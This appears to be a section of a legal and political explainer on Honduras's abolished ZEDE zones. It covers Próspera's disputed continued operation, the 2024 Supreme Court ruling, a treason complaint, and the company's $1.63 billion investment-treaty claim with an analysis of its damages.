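Honduras has abolished its zones twice, first in April 2022, when Congress repealed the ZEDE law, and again in September 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that the law and the constitutional amendments behind it had been void from the start. Próspera disputes the effect of both decisions and has stayed open, and no authority has closed it. A friendlier government has been dealing with Próspera again since 2026, although the state's attorney has accused the zone's chief official of treason.

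### Who opposed the zones, and why

Opposition began before Próspera existed. After Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow the first zones, opponents collected signatures across the country and filed more than 50 constitutional challenges (Trucchi, 2026). An association of jurists accused President Lobo, the president of Congress and 126 deputies of treason. Opponents argued that Congress had no right to hand territory and judicial power to investors. Critics also expected companies to use the zones to evade tax, a concern that LatinNews' *In brief* (2024) mentions alongside sovereignty. The zones were among the main issues in the elections of 2021 and 2025.

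People in Crawfish Rock, the village next to Próspera, feared losing their land. They had some reason to, because the organic law contained an expropriation clause, and a family with no registered title would have had little evidence to show an arbitrator.

On the mainland, the conflict involves the Garifuna. Honduras Próspera Inc. decided in early 2018 to expand to Port Satuyé, in the city of La Ceiba, according to Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025). Pineda describes Satuyé as indigenous territory and objects that nobody consulted the Garifuna about the investments planned there. Honduras has ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which requires governments to consult indigenous and tribal peoples about measures that affect them. Pineda also expects new residential and industrial districts to compete with existing communities for water and electricity.

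Radio Progreso's editorial of 29 September 2026 complains that the government left Próspera alone but ordered the eviction of a Garifuna camp whose occupants wanted Honduras to comply with four judgments of the Inter-American Court. Other communities worry that the model will spread. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026) reports that Indigenous leaders in the La Mosquitia region denounced a project called Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, which they compared to a ZEDE. They said its promoter, New Land LLC, had presented it without consulting them.

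Próspera responds to most of these criticisms. It describes itself as a local government under Honduran jurisdiction. Próspera ZEDE says that it accepts only land whose owners volunteer it and refuses any that the state has expropriated. Its labour rules require employers to pay at least 110% of the national minimum wage and put a further 25% of pay into accounts the employee owns, or to pay 125% and put in 10%. It also bans activities that damage living coral. In its memorial, the company says that local authorities and neighbouring communities supported it in 2018 and 2019.

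The land policy is better than the organic law required, and a villager would have good reason to welcome it. But the zone sets the policy itself, and neighbours who aren't residents have no vote on whether to keep it. The wage rules benefit the people Próspera employs, but they don't address the objection to a company helping to write the law. The support the company cites dates from before the 2021 campaign, when the zones became a national issue.

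### The repeal of 2022

Xiomara Castro, the candidate of the left-wing party Libre, won the presidency on 28 November 2021 after campaigning against the zones. Próspera's timing was fortunate and may have been planned in case the government changed. Honduras Próspera Inc. had signed a legal stability agreement on 9 March and amended it on 18 November, ten days before the vote. Colindres, appointed by the committee that oversaw the zones, became Technical Secretary on 28 January 2022, the day after Castro took office. His seven-year term runs until January 2029.

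ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) distinguishes between two decrees that Congress unanimously approved in April 2022. Decree 33-2022, published on 26 April, repealed the organic law. The decision describes Decree 32-2022, published on 21 April, only as "seeking to remove" the ZEDE articles from the constitution, because an amendment needs a second vote.

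The repeal removed the statute that allowed new zones, but its effect on existing zones was less clear. The organic law's ten-year transition clause would protect Próspera until at least April 2032. Próspera claims up to 50 years of protection under its stability agreement, which would last until 2071 if the period began in 2021. Deloitte's *Legal Alert 02 24* (2024) explains that such agreements exist to keep the organic law in force after a repeal.

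On this reading, Congress closed the regime to new zones and left Próspera almost untouched. The reading fits the text of the organic law well, but it means one Congress could stop all later ones from changing course for half a century. It also helps newcomers less than it helps the original investors. A company that joined Próspera in 2020 had a right that the transition clause could preserve. One that joined in 2023 acquired its rights after the repeal, so it has to argue that the promoter's contract kept the whole system running, including the power to admit new members.

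The promoter's lawyers objected in a letter to the government dated the same day as the published repeal. The letter, White & Case's *Honduras Próspera v Republic of Honduras* (2022), cites tens of millions of dollars invested since 2018 and restates the company's commitment to Honduras. The company filed its treaty claim that December.

### The amendment Congress never finished

Congress never held the second vote that Decree 32-2022 needed. Castro's party had fewer than half the seats, so it would have needed the opposition's support again.

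From 2022 to 2024, the constitution still provided for ZEDEs, but no statute explained how to run one. Próspera could describe itself as a form of local government that the constitution recognised. A later Congress could also have revived the programme by passing a new organic law, without amending the constitution. The government could answer that the constitution only authorised the zones, and that their Technical Secretary, tax and company registry all came from the repealed law. Both positions were reasonable, and the Supreme Court struck down the constitutional articles before anyone had settled the question.

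### The ruling of September 2024

The case that ended the regime has a 2021 file number, which suggests that it began before the repeal. As in 2012, it went from the Constitutional Chamber to the full Supreme Court. According to a 2024 book from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the Chamber declared the zones void from their origin and the Supreme Court confirmed this. The full court of 15 decided by majority on 20 September 2024.

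The court struck down both Decree 236-2012, which had amended three articles of the constitution, and Decree 120-2013, which contained the organic law, according to Deloitte's *Legal Alert 05 24* (2024). *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that the court found the decrees violated unamendable articles on matters including the organisation of the territory, the justice system and economic planning. The ruling thus removed the zones' constitutional basis, which the unratified decree had failed to do. The anti-repeal clauses did not apply to the ruling because they restrain only Congress.

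Castro called the decision "patriotic, historic and just" and said that justice meant not selling off the country's territory in pieces. Centroamérica360's *Corte Suprema de Honduras declara inconstitucionales las zonas de empleo* reported that the president of Congress also celebrated, while opposition politicians warned of the risks. Investors deserve some sympathy on one point, because the same court had upheld the framework in 2014, and anyone who bought land or registered a company in the next ten years had relied on that ruling.

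Lawyers also disagree about whether the court could rule this way. In a chapter of Criterio.hn's *Dialogos constitucionales* (2026), Joaquín Mejía Rivera discusses two of the disputed questions: whether judges can strike down a law that Congress has already repealed, and whether they can do so retroactively. There is a good practical argument that they can strike down a repealed law in this case, because the organic law was supposed to keep protecting investors for decades after its repeal and so still had effects for a court to end. The question of retroactivity is harder, because the constitution provides that a ruling of this kind abolishes the law, and abolishing a law usually affects only the future.

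### What "void from the start" means

The Honduran court ended the law *ex tunc* ("from then"), which means it treated the law as though it had never existed. A ruling *ex nunc* ("from now on") would have stopped the law on the day of the decision and left earlier acts alone.

The choice matters because every public act in Próspera depends on the ZEDE law. If the law never existed, the committee had no power to appoint a Technical Secretary, and the Technical Secretary had no power to issue a charter or authorise a registry. A strict application of the ruling would undo all these acts back to 2013. Próspera maintains that the ruling spares settled matters.

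| Made under the ZEDE law | If the ruling reaches everything | If it spares settled matters |
|---|---|---|
| The zone as a public body | It never had legal personality | Its past acts stand, but its power over new ones is doubtful |
| A company registered in 2020 | It never existed as a Próspera company | It survives |
| A company registered in 2026 | The same | Probably unprotected, since nothing was settled before the ruling |
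| Land sold inside the zone | Ownership depends on the national registry | Completed sales stand |
| A contract between two businesses | It probably survives under ordinary contract law | It survives |
| Tax paid to the zone | Honduras could claim national tax for the same years | Closed tax years stand |

Companies have the most to lose in the middle column. If a company never existed, its owner was trading personally and may owe its debts. Many legal systems limit this risk by treating a badly formed company as real for people who dealt with it in good faith. But they often hold whoever acted for the company personally liable, which would leave little protection for a founder who came to Próspera for limited liability.

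Land is somewhat safer. Próspera's plots were in Honduras's national property registry before they joined the zone, so an original owner can point to that entry. Someone who bought an apartment recorded only in the zone's register is in a weaker position. That buyer still has a contract and a receipt, and could ask the seller to transfer whatever the national registry recognises, but that might be only a share of the plot the building stands on.

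A business on the island could owe large back taxes. Suppose a clinic has annual revenue of $1 million and a profit of $200,000. It pays Próspera 1% of revenue, or $10,000. At Honduras's ordinary company rate of 25%, it would owe $50,000 a year. A strict tax office could claim the whole amount and give no credit for the payments to Próspera, on the grounds that Próspera never legally existed. Over five years, the claim would be $250,000 before interest.

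Ordinary contracts are the most likely to survive the abolition of the zones. Two companies that agree on a price and a delivery date don't need a ZEDE to make the agreement binding, as long as both companies still legally exist. They might lose the zone's arbitration rules if their contract relied on those rules without including its own arbitration clause.

### Próspera's case for carrying on

Próspera first responded to the ruling by pausing applications for residency and e-residency in September 2024, according to the timeline in its *Principles of a Prósperian*. In October, Colindres, the Technical Secretary, determined that the zone could continue as usual and that his own office had survived the ruling. The official gazette published the ruling on 25 November, and Próspera reopened applications in December.

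Próspera's best argument rests on Article 94 of the Law on Constitutional Justice, the statute that governs constitutional rulings. In Radio América's *Asesor legal de las ZEDES*, Colindres says that under this article a finding of unconstitutionality does not affect "consolidated legal situations", including authorisations, contracts and licences. Most legal systems have a similar rule, because otherwise a successful challenge to an old law would reopen many finished transactions. The court's decision to make its ruling retroactive (*ex tunc*) is unlikely to have erased Article 94, which was not among the laws it struck down.

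Much depends on what the article protects. A building permit issued in 2019 and a building finished in 2021 look settled, but that doesn't mean the office that issued the permit may keep issuing new ones in 2026. Colindres counts the authorisations themselves as consolidated, which for Próspera would include the zone's own power to govern. If a court accepted this, no ruling could close a public body that was already open when the judges ruled.

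Próspera ZEDE also cites Article 96 of the constitution, which prohibits retroactive laws outside criminal cases. This argument is stronger against the 2022 repeal, which was a law, than against the 2024 ruling, which was a court decision. A judge could say that the ruling changed nothing retroactively and only recognised that the amendments had never been valid.

The stability agreement has a similar gap. It protects Honduras Próspera Inc. if Congress changes the law, but the official who signed it drew that authority from the law that the court voided. The agreement may still have legal consequences abroad, since a state can owe compensation for promises its officials had no authority to make. Only an arbitral tribunal or a court could decide whether Honduras owes it here.

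Próspera also relies on treaties, which it says supersede changes in domestic legislation. Article 18 of the constitution does give treaties priority over statutes, but it doesn't place them above the constitution, and the court ruled against the zones on constitutional grounds. Investment treaty claims also usually lead to damages, and paying damages to the promoter wouldn't make a translation company's registration valid in Honduras.

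Colindres also calls the ruling a political act. It may have been, but that argument doesn't help Próspera much. Próspera relies on a 2014 ruling from a court that Congress had purged, so if political motives discredit a judgment, they discredit that one too.

According to Próspera's timeline, Deloitte issued a legal opinion in December 2024 confirming the zone's right to continue, and four Honduran constitutional lawyers wrote letters to the same effect. These opinions can reassure an investor or a bank, but no Honduran judge has to follow them. Other advisers to foreign investors are more cautious. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) states that the zones "remain legally void".

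Business has continued regardless, and Próspera counted 250 companies by December 2024. Coinbase invested the following month. Erick Brimen's figure of 483 legal entities for March 2026 implies that roughly half of them joined after the ruling. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but a large share of Próspera's companies can't claim that they registered before the ruling. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reported that the promoter agreed in July 2026 to collaborate on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA.

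### A friendlier government

Nasry Asfura, whose National Party created the zones, took office as president in late January 2026. He moved to return Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank arbitration body that Castro's government had left. He did so despite objections from civil-society and Indigenous groups, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026).

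 The ratification reached the World Bank on 17 July, according to ICSID (2026).

Pineda dates an agreement with Próspera to the same day. Eddy Ordóñez, the minister for economic development, signed it with Colindres. Pineda says it recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors, and that Próspera will promote investment in energy, tourism, real estate, creative industries and data centres. Pineda opposes the agreement and summarises it without quoting its terms, so it is unclear whether the ministry agreed only to promote Honduras jointly or also accepted Próspera's laws or registry, which would be much more significant.

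Even a generous agreement would have limited legal effect, because a minister can't overrule the Supreme Court or revive a law it has voided. That would take another constitutional amendment, and the court has already struck down two. The agreement is more useful as protection against enforcement, since a ministry that has just signed a document with the Technical Secretary is unlikely to ask the police to close his office. Próspera could also cite it as evidence that the executive still regards the zone as a public body.

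### The civil prosecutor and the treason complaint

Two months later, Próspera tested the limits of this tolerance by naming Alberto Hernández Franks its "civil prosecutor" on 15 September, Honduras's Independence Day. The organic law had provided for each zone to have its own prosecutors, and Próspera believes it still has the power to appoint them. Its opponents saw a private enclave appointing a law officer on the national holiday.

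The Procuraduría, the office of the state attorney, represents Honduras in lawsuits. Its head, Dagoberto Aspra, had at first considered talks with Próspera to settle the legal conflict, as Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. The appointment changed his mind. By 21 September the office had filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and Hernández Franks for treason and usurping public functions, as Quintero (2026) reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*.

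Colindres is accused of treason over a job title because Article 2 of the constitution defines treason to include usurping the powers of the state. The article sets no time limit on prosecution, so he could face the charge under a later government even if this one drops it. The Public Ministry, a separate body, decides whether the complaint leads to a prosecution. Aspra's office promised to send it the 2024 ruling, social media posts and public statements as evidence.

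Aspra argues that the regime was void from the start and that no act or appointment made under it is valid. This reasoning applies to more than the prosecutor. If he is right, the registration of every Próspera company would also be invalid, and the minister would have signed the July agreement with a man who held no public office.

The next day, Próspera offered to hold talks with the state attorney and other public and private institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Council had proposed something similar on 18 September. Its director, Gabriela Castellanos, accepted that the zones were unconstitutional but thought that the authorities still had to work out what Próspera could and couldn't do. She was right that the ruling left a gap, since abolishing the regime didn't settle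 what should happen to its companies, workers and land.

Little seems to have followed. Radio Progreso complained on 29 September that Congress, the courts, the presidency and the Public Ministry had all said and done nothing, unlike the state attorney. Aspra expected the arbitrators in the treaty case to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. In late November, Pineda was still attacking the government for giving the zone legitimacy.

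### What a company registered there can rely on

For now, a company can rely on Próspera itself. The registry takes applications, and the zone still appoints officials under the title of a ZEDE of the Republic of Honduras, as in Próspera ZEDE's *Indefinite Extension of the Appointment and Designation of Assistant ZEDE Manager* (2026), issued in February. The ruling may never affect dealings between two businesses that both accept the zone's rules.

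The Supreme Court ruling becomes a problem when someone outside Próspera has a reason to cite it. Suppose the Spanish developer's translation company does $20,000 of work for a hotel in Tegucigalpa, and the hotel refuses to pay. The company sues in a Honduran court, and the hotel replies that the company doesn't exist because the registry that created it never had any authority. The judge has the ruling to apply, whatever the government's attitude to Próspera.

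A company's legal position would then depend heavily on when it registered. A company formed before the April 2022 repeal can invoke the transition clause and Article 94. One formed between the repeal and the ruling must first argue that the promoter's stability agreement kept the registry lawful, and can then try Article 94 too. Companies formed since the ruling have the weakest position, because they registered after the highest court had declared the regime void. They would include every company that an AI agent has formed through Próspera's 2026 service.

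Foreign courts might not treat a Próspera company any better, since many would look to the law of the place where it is registered. That place is Honduras, whose highest court has ruled that the zone's law was never valid. A foreign judge could still recognize the company out of fairness, particularly if the other side had dealt with it for years, but the company would have to argue for recognition that a Delaware company gets automatically.

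Próspera also depends on a few people. Colindres is Technical Secretary and has acted as manager of the contractor that runs the registry. If prosecutors charged him, the zone could lose the person who signs its rules. The assistant manager can stand in at the contractor, but only if the Technical Secretary and the zone's trust designate him. Replacing the Technical Secretary would be harder. The law gave that power to the national committee, but the ruling also voided that committee. The same problem arises when Colindres's term ends in January 2029. Hondurans elect a new president later that year.

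A human-owned firm can survive the loss of its registration. The developer could bring the claim against the hotel in their own name and register a new company in Spain within weeks, but would have to answer for the old company's debts. A firm with humans only on paper would depend on its nominee being willing to do the same. An ownerless firm has nobody to inherit its contracts or property, so if a court decided that the company had never existed, the AI would have only the passwords it already held.

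## What can Próspera win from its investment-treaty claim?

Honduras Próspera Inc., the company that founded the zone, is suing Honduras before an international tribunal over the 2022 repeal and the 2024 court ruling. If it wins, it will most likely receive money. It is claiming $1.63 billion, much less than the $11 billion in many headlines.

### How investor–state arbitration works

A foreign investor with a grievance against a government can sue in that country's courts, but may doubt that the judges will rule against their own state. In investor–state arbitration, the investor instead sues before a private tribunal, under a treaty that sets out how each country must treat investors from the others. Each government agrees in the treaty to arbitrate future claims, so the investor can file one without asking the state's permission.

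Usually each side picks one arbitrator and a third presides. The three arbitrators decide whether the state broke the treaty and what it owes. They can't repeal a law or overrule a supreme court. The loser has no ordinary appeal, though a separate committee can annul an award for serious defects, such as a corrupt arbitrator.

Member states of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration body, must enforce the financial part of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. But a winning investor still has to find assets it can seize, because most countries protect embassies, central bank reserves and similar state property from creditors.

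Próspera's claim relies on CAFTA-DR, the trade treaty between the United States, Central American states and the Dominican Republic.

### The claimants and the stability agreement

In its February 2025 decision, published by ICSID, the tribunal lists three American companies as claimants: Honduras Próspera Inc., its affiliate Próspera Arbitration Center LLC, and St. John's Bay Development Company LLC, which manages the group's land and construction in the zone.

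The companies asked Honduras for consultations in June 2022 and gave notice of a claim in September. Honduras seems not to have answered either letter. They filed their request for arbitration in December, and ICSID registered it in February 2023 as case ARB/23/2. The companies chose the American lawyer David Rivkin as an arbitrator, and ICSID's Secretary-General appointed the other two, including the tribunal's president, Juan Fernández-Armesto of Spain. Honduras's failed attempt to disqualify Rivkin held up the case for almost six months.

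The claim rests on both the treaty and the 2021 legal stability agreement, which Próspera's Technical Secretary signed in the name of Honduras. The agreement promises the company and its affiliates freedom from discrimination, continued treaty rights, and stable law and policy. It also lets the company take claims for money to ICSID.

Honduras denies that the agreement binds it, and the tribunal has left that question for the main phase of the case. Honduras has a reasonable argument, because the organic law let the developer nominate the official who signed for the state. The company can reply that the same law expressly authorized that official to sign such agreements.

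The agreement's protection is also shorter than the 50 years Próspera usually cites. According to the tribunal's summary, it lasts until 15 January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first. On this wording, the 2022 repeal means the protection ends in April 2032. To reach 50 years, the company needs Honduras's treaty with Kuwait.

### What the three treaty claims must show

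In its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the full statement of its case, Honduras Próspera Inc. asks the tribunal to find that Honduras broke three articles of CAFTA-DR. In its 2022 request, the company had also cited an article on moving money across borders, but it doesn't ask for a finding on that article in the memorial.

The most-favoured-nation claim depends on the 50-year guarantee in the Kuwait treaty. CAFTA-DR requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than comparable investors from other countries. Próspera has to show that this rule applies to a promise in another treaty as well as to treatment Honduras has actually given. Honduras could answer that it has never treated a Kuwaiti investor in a ZEDE any better, because the repeal ended the regime for everyone. Próspera's forecast of its lost income extends beyond 2049, so if this claim fails, Honduras can argue that most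 of that income falls outside the protected period.

The claim about the minimum standard of treatment is broader. CAFTA-DR promises foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", which the company says includes respect for their legitimate expectations. To win on this basis, the company must show that it invested because of specific promises that Honduras made and then broke. Alternatively, it can show that officials acted arbitrarily, discriminated against it or harassed it. Lawyers disagree about whether a disappointed expectation alone is enough, because CAFTA-DR ties the standard to customary international law, which protects investors less than some other treaties do.

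The company has good evidence that Honduras made promises. Honduran officials recruited its founders, and the president advertised the zones at the United Nations in 2014. Honduras can argue that a careful investor should have known the new zones might fail, because its Supreme Court had struck down the earlier ones in 2012.

Some of the alleged interference would matter to any business in the zone. The claimants allege that the tax authority stopped processing tax-number requests from companies formed in Próspera, and that the national commercial registry refused to record company minutes that mentioned transactions there. If so, a company could be in good standing with Próspera's registry and still be unable to deal with the Honduran state.

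Próspera makes its expropriation claim conditionally, arguing that Honduras has expropriated its rights if Honduras takes the position that they no longer exist. Under CAFTA-DR, a state may take a foreign investor's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with prompt and adequate compensation. A law that destroys an investment's value can count as an indirect taking, even if the owner keeps the title.

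The condition is there because Próspera is still open. Próspera acknowledges in its memorial that Honduras has not forced the zone to close. It has also registered hundreds of companies since the repeal, so it can't easily argue that it has lost everything. The state attorney's complaint of September 2026 may help it make that argument, because the complaint treats every act under the ZEDE regime as void. But the cooperation agreement that a minister signed with Próspera two months earlier is evidence against a total loss.

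The company also alleges breaches of the stability agreement and the zone's charter. These claims could succeed even if the tribunal rejected some of the treaty claims, but only if those documents bind Honduras.

### Why the tribunal rejected Honduras's first objection

Honduras first tried to end the case by arguing that the companies should have gone to its own courts. It relied on a paragraph in its 1988 decree approving the ICSID convention. The paragraph, which Congress had placed between the convention's last article and the list of signatures, required investors to use up all remedies in Honduras before going to ICSID. Honduras doesn't seem to have notified ICSID of this requirement or raised it in four earlier cases.

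The tribunal nevertheless thought the requirement was probably valid when Honduras adopted it. It rejected the objection on 26 February 2025 for two other reasons.

One argument was that CAFTA-DR had overridden the decree. The treaty requires investors to give up their right to start or continue local proceedings over the same measures before they can go to arbitration, so Honduras couldn't also require them to pursue a case to its highest court. CAFTA-DR also came later than the decree, and the Honduran constitution gives treaties priority over ordinary laws.

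The tribunal also found that going to court would have been futile. Honduras had suggested that the companies challenge the repeal in the Supreme Court, but by then that court had upheld the repeal and, in a 2024 ruling that helped Próspera's treaty claim, declared the whole ZEDE regime void. Honduras argued that the tribunal should consider only the situation in December 2022. The tribunal disagreed, and added that a challenge to the regime was already before the Supreme Court at that time.

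Honduras conceded that the objection would have failed if the companies had chosen the United Nations arbitration rules, which CAFTA-DR also allows. The decision therefore settled where the companies could sue, but not whether Honduras had done anything wrong.

### The case since 2025

ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025) set the rules for the main phase in May 2025, and the companies filed their memorial that October. In January 2026 Honduras asked the tribunal to hear its objections to jurisdiction (the tribunal's power to decide the case) before anything else. This split, called bifurcation, can save years if an objection ends the case but wastes time if none does.

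The tribunal refused on 19 March. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) describes six objections, four of which could not have disposed of the whole claim even if they succeeded. The other two are more serious:

- *Essential security.* CAFTA-DR lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Honduras argues that this exception removes the entire case from the tribunal's power. The tribunal's provisional view is that the exception concerns the merits, and that it might not cover the claims under the stability agreement.
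- *An unlawful zone.* Honduras argues that Próspera was never set up in accordance with the ZEDE law, so the companies have no lawful investment to protect. The tribunal thought that it would have to examine how the zone was created and how Honduras behaved at the time, which it would need to do for the merits anyway.

Honduras keeps all six objections and can add others. The objection that the zone was unlawful could still defeat the claim, since tribunals often refuse to protect investments that broke the host state's law from the start. The national committee certified Próspera on the day it applied, which could suggest careless vetting. But the committee was a Honduran authority and kept approving the zone's rules for years, and a state has difficulty relying on a defect that its own officials accepted.

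A jurisdictional objection can defeat a large claim, as another Honduran case shows. Sarmiento (2026), in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*, reports that a different tribunal dismissed a Mexican company's $460 million claim on 30 September 2026. Most of the tribunal's members found that the dispute concerned financial services, which the relevant treaty chapter excluded. In Próspera's case, both sides will have to argue everything, including damages, before the tribunal rules on any of Honduras's objections.

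The state attorney expected the arbitrators to inspect the investments on Roatán and in La Ceiba in October 2026. It isn't clear whether they did. Finished buildings could help Próspera by showing that the project was real, while the empty land around them could help Honduras by showing how far the project was from the city the company had forecast. The tribunal has not yet ruled on the merits.

### $10.8 billion or $1.63 billion?

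In its 2022 request, Honduras Próspera estimated that its losses would be at least several billion dollars and "as high as US$ 10.775 billion" if Honduras destroyed the rest of its investment. The company made this estimate before presenting its detailed evidence on damages.

The 2025 memorial replaces the earlier figure with a definite claim. The company first asks for restitution, meaning that Honduras would recognise its rights again and pay for the years of delay. If Honduras doesn't do this, the company wants $1.63 billion for its investments and $1 million in moral damages for threats and harm to its reputation. Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) uses the newer figure.

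The memorial still includes a figure of $10.6 billion, which probably adds to the confusion. This is the average value of the company's business plan under four scenarios, and the company doesn't ask for it as damages. The lowest scenario assumes 80,000 residents in 2049 and values the plan at $1.4 billion, while the highest assumes more than 1.6 million residents and values it at $26.4 billion. The company weights the scenarios equally, so the highest accounts for over 60% of the average.

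Honduras's public-sector budget for 2025 was about 430 billion lempiras, or roughly $16 billion. An award of $1.63 billion would equal about a tenth of that budget, or about $150 per person. The older figure would have equaled about two-thirds of the budget.

The debt would also grow if Honduras didn't pay. The company wants interest at four percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars. If SOFR were 4%, the first year's interest would be about $130 million.

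### How the company calculates its loss

Damages are supposed to put the investor where it would have been if the state had kept its promises. The company's experts, from the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, therefore estimate what its business would have been worth without the repeal and subtract what it is worth now.

The experts use a discounted cash flow analysis, which forecasts a business's future income and calculates what it is worth today. Income counts for less the later or riskier it is. At the experts' rate of 9.37% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $41 today. The forecast covers the company's two main sources of income, which are its profits from land and its share of the zone's taxes and fees.

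Because Próspera was a young business, the experts also allow for the chance that it would have failed anyway. They estimate a 69.8% chance of success from the five-year survival rates of American property and management companies, leaving out firms that closed voluntarily. The later expansion on Roatán needs the first phase to succeed as well, so its chance is 69.8% of 69.8%, or 48.7%.

| Part of the business | Value | Chance | Value × chance |
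|---|---|---|---|
| First city on Roatán, 60,000 residents | $1.1 billion | 69.8% | $0.77 billion |
| Port and industrial park at La Ceiba | $0.30 billion | 69.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Later expansion on Roatán | $1.3 billion | 48.7% | $0.63 billion |
| Land and buildings if the project fails | $0.35 billion | 30.2% | $0.11 billion |
| *Expected value without the repeal* | | | *About $1.7 billion* |
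| Less the value of what the company has now | | | $0.06 billion |
| *Damages claimed* | | | *$1.63 billion* |

The last column uses rounded figures, so it doesn't add up exactly.

The method is standard, but the odds look much too favourable. A property company can survive for five years by renting out a few buildings, whereas "success" here means a city of 60,000 people, and Próspera had just over 200 full-time residents in April 2025. The experts also checked the company's growth assumptions against six places that are among the most successful of their kind, including Singapore, Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Dubai's financial centre. UNCTAD has found that many special economic zones attract few investors, so a wider comparison would probably be less flattering.

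The experts also halved the extra allowance for the risk of doing business in Honduras, arguing that a ZEDE's autonomy insulated it from the national economy. Halving the allowance may be fair for inflation or a badly run ministry, but it is hard to defend for political risk, since Congress and the Supreme Court could end that autonomy.

With a 10% chance of success, the same method would give damages of about $410 million. With no chance of success, it would still give about $290 million, because the experts value the company's land and buildings at $354 million with the ZEDE regime and $65 million without it. The higher value comes from an appraisal in February 2024, nearly two years after the repeal, so Honduras could question whether the repeal destroyed most of the property's value.

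If the tribunal found the forecasts too speculative, it could instead award what the company had spent. In its memorial, the company puts this at $166.3 million and calls it the minimum it should recover.

| Possible basis for an award | Amount | Share of Honduras's 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $166 million | 1% |
| The experts' method with no chance of success | $290 million | 2% |
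| The experts' method with a 10% chance | $410 million | 3% |
| The company's claim | $1.63 billion | 10% |

The company defends its approach by citing awards in which tribunals used forecasts for projects that had barely begun. In *Tethyan v. Pakistan*, a mining company won over $4 billion for a mine it had never built. That precedent is a real danger for Honduras, but a new city's income is harder to forecast than a mine's. Geologists can measure the ore, and it sells at a world price, whereas the city's income depends on tens of thousands of people deciding to move there. If Próspera wins, an award in the low hundreds of millions of dollars seems more likely than the full amount.

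### Leaving ICSID and coming back

Castro's government gave notice in February 2024 that Honduras was leaving ICSID, and the exit took effect on 25 August. This didn't end Próspera's case, because the ICSID convention preserves consent to arbitration that a state gave before its notice, and in 2022 the companies had accepted Honduras's offer to arbitrate. Honduras took part in a tribunal hearing in December 2024.

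The exit had a limited effect on new claims too, because American investors could still sue under the United Nations arbitration rules, which CAFTA-DR also offers. Their awards would have been harder to enforce than ICSID awards, since national courts have more grounds to refuse awards made under other rules.

President Asfura's government reversed Honduras's withdrawal from ICSID, and membership resumed on 16 August 2026. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that the government hoped to attract foreign investment and that the central bank's president said membership helps to provide clear rules. *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026) also describes the return as a message to investors.

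The case had never stopped, so the return didn't strengthen Próspera's legal arguments or change the sum it claims. The return may make an award easier to collect in practice, because a government that has just rejoined to reassure investors would embarrass itself by refusing to pay.

### Do such claims deter legitimate lawmaking?

Critics of investor–state arbitration worry about regulatory chill, in which a government abandons a law it is entitled to pass because it can't afford the possible claim. The threat of a large payout can be enough to cause this, especially in a poor country, even if no tribunal strikes down the law. A state also has to pay its lawyers even if it wins.

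Próspera's case gives the critics several good examples. Congress passed the repeal unanimously, and the country's highest court ruled against the zones on constitutional grounds, yet three arbitrators, none of them Honduran, may decide what those acts will cost. The treaty lets the company sue but not the villagers of Crawfish Rock. The tribunal turned down three outside applicants who asked to submit their views, at least for the time being. The guarantee that Honduras allegedly broke would have bound about a dozen successive presidents.

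Defenders of the claim reply that it doesn't threaten ordinary lawmaking. Under CAFTA-DR, non-discriminatory rules to protect public health, safety or the environment rarely count as indirect expropriation. Próspera alleges that Honduras promised not to change a particular set of rules, used that promise to attract investors and then broke it. A country with a history of sudden policy changes may attract long-term projects only if its promises are costly to break. Honduras could also have stopped creating new zones while leaving the existing one alone.

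The company adds that the zones weren't as unpopular as the government suggested. It cites a 2022 poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters gave opposition to ZEDEs as a main reason for their vote. But people can oppose a policy without voting mainly because of it, so the poll is weak evidence of support for the zones.

The defenders are right that a state should compensate people who spent money relying on its promises, but their argument is weaker when the damages include decades of forecast profits. An award of $166 million would make Congress think carefully before breaking its word, while an award of $1.63 billion would make Honduras pay for a city nobody has built, based on a promise one government made on behalf of the next twelve.

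### Why an award wouldn't restore the zone

The company says it would prefer to keep building Próspera, but no award can guarantee that. CAFTA-DR lets a tribunal order the return of property, but the order must let the state pay damages instead. Honduras could therefore lose on every point, pay the damages and still treat the zone as void.

A large award might even hasten the end of the zone. The $1.63 billion would compensate the company for losing its decades-long right to run Próspera. If Honduras paid in full, it could reasonably object to the company still collecting taxes and fees under that right. The company would also have less reason to maintain a registry that brings in little money.

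A settlement is more promising. El Heraldo reported that Próspera proposed talks in September 2026, and the government might prefer a deal to paying a tenth of its budget. It could offer tax numbers, a promise not to close the zone's offices or a conversion to another kind of economic zone. It couldn't revive the ZEDE regime by agreement alone, because that would take a constitutional amendment. A company registered in Próspera would benefit from a settlement only if the terms covered the registry.

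### Could an e-resident or an AI-run firm bring its own claim?

An investment treaty covers only investors from the countries that signed it. E-residency doesn't change anyone's nationality, so two e-residents with identical companies can have different rights. An American could try to claim under CAFTA-DR, and the Spanish developer from earlier sections under Honduras's 1996 treaty with Spain, which also provides for ICSID arbitration. An e-resident whose country has no investment treaty with Honduras would have only the Honduran courts and the zone's own arbitration centre.

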